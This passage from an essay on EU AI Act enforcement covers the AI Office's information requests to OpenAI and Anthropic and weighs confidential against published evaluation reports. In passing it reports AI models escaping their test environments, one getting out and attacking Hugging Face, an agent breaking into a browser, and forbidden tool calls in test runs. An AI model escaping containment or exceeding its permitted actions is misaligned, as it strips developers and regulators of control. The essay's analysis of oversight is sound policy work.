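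Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. The Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. Companies with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

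The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another covered copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

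Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq puts the number that received the copyright questions at more than 30. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed a total of more than 30 on 1 September, which fits her numbers better than Mondaq's. The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on carrying out outside evaluations.

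By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let it rerun the invented hacking test on both harnesses without relying on the company's figures.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November that the AI Office was analysing the companies' answers to the first safety questions. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that a formal investigation was also possible. Some headlines had already announced an investigation, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, but that article describes requests for information.

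The incidents have also led to a dispute over whether the Act applies to models still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do if a model gets out and affects the European market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, Model Reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market. If a company tests a model, finds it dangerous and never releases it in Europe, the AI Office may never see the results.

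### Confidential reports or published ones

Confidentiality is most clearly useful when the details of a test are dangerous. OpenAI did not publish its scenarios for biological attacks or name the browser that Astra broke into. A Model Report can include such information, and the code allows redactions only where national security law requires them. But a regulator that holds dangerous material becomes another target for thieves. In May a Commission spokesperson could not give specifics about how the Commission would protect its access to models.

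Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy. The AI Act's confidentiality article, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and others who enforce the Act to protect them. This protection makes sense for an elicitation technique that took months to develop and that a rival could copy quickly, but it is much harder to see what a company would lose by publishing the number of attempts it allowed.

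Supporters of confidential reporting can also argue that companies will be more candid with a regulator than with the public. The British polling inquiry gives this some support, since all nine firms handed over individual records they did not normally publish. But the inquiry could not punish anyone, whereas the AI Office can fine companies, so their lawyers have reason to review a confidential report almost as carefully as a public one.

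The early European experience is not encouraging. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies may not have been withholding information, because she added that they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Her remarks were also about incidents rather than test results, which companies may report more fully.

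Publication brings in more readers, some of whom have a strong motive to look for mistakes. OpenAI, whose model had scored badly, found the problem with ARC Prize's harness, and Masters and colleagues found the forbidden tool calls in GAP. If the harness and the run records had gone only to a regulator, finding either fault would have depended on a few officials having the time to look.

The AI Office may be short of time. In July 2025 the chairs of the code's safety chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised its staff but wrote that they were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. Staffing may have improved since then, and the Commission now has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But the panel has to advise on every model, while a rival developer's engineers can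 spend a week on a single test.

A regulator might be better able than the public to replicate evaluations. Outsiders can rarely test the version of a model without safeguards or obtain private test questions, but the Commission can demand access to both and appoint experts to repeat the work. Its replications would probably be fewer and better informed than outsiders'. They would also need money and computing power, which many independent researchers also lack.

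Publication is much better for checking the regulator. If the AI Office overlooked the change of harness, or accepted a poor explanation because it wanted to avoid a dispute with a large company, nobody outside could tell from the public summary. Verdict reports that the AI Office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knew about the change could use them, but an outside researcher wouldn't know there was anything to complain about.

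The European system can't yet show whether a regulator catches more errors than public readers would, because enforcement is only months old and the AI Office is still working through the first replies. The AI Office could start to supply that evidence by publishing a yearly count of the mistakes it finds in Model Reports, without naming companies or describing dangerous tests. It could also state how many of those mistakes a reader of the public summary could have found, which would show how much the confidential detail had contributed. A count of zero could mean either that the reports were accurate or that nobody had checked them closely.
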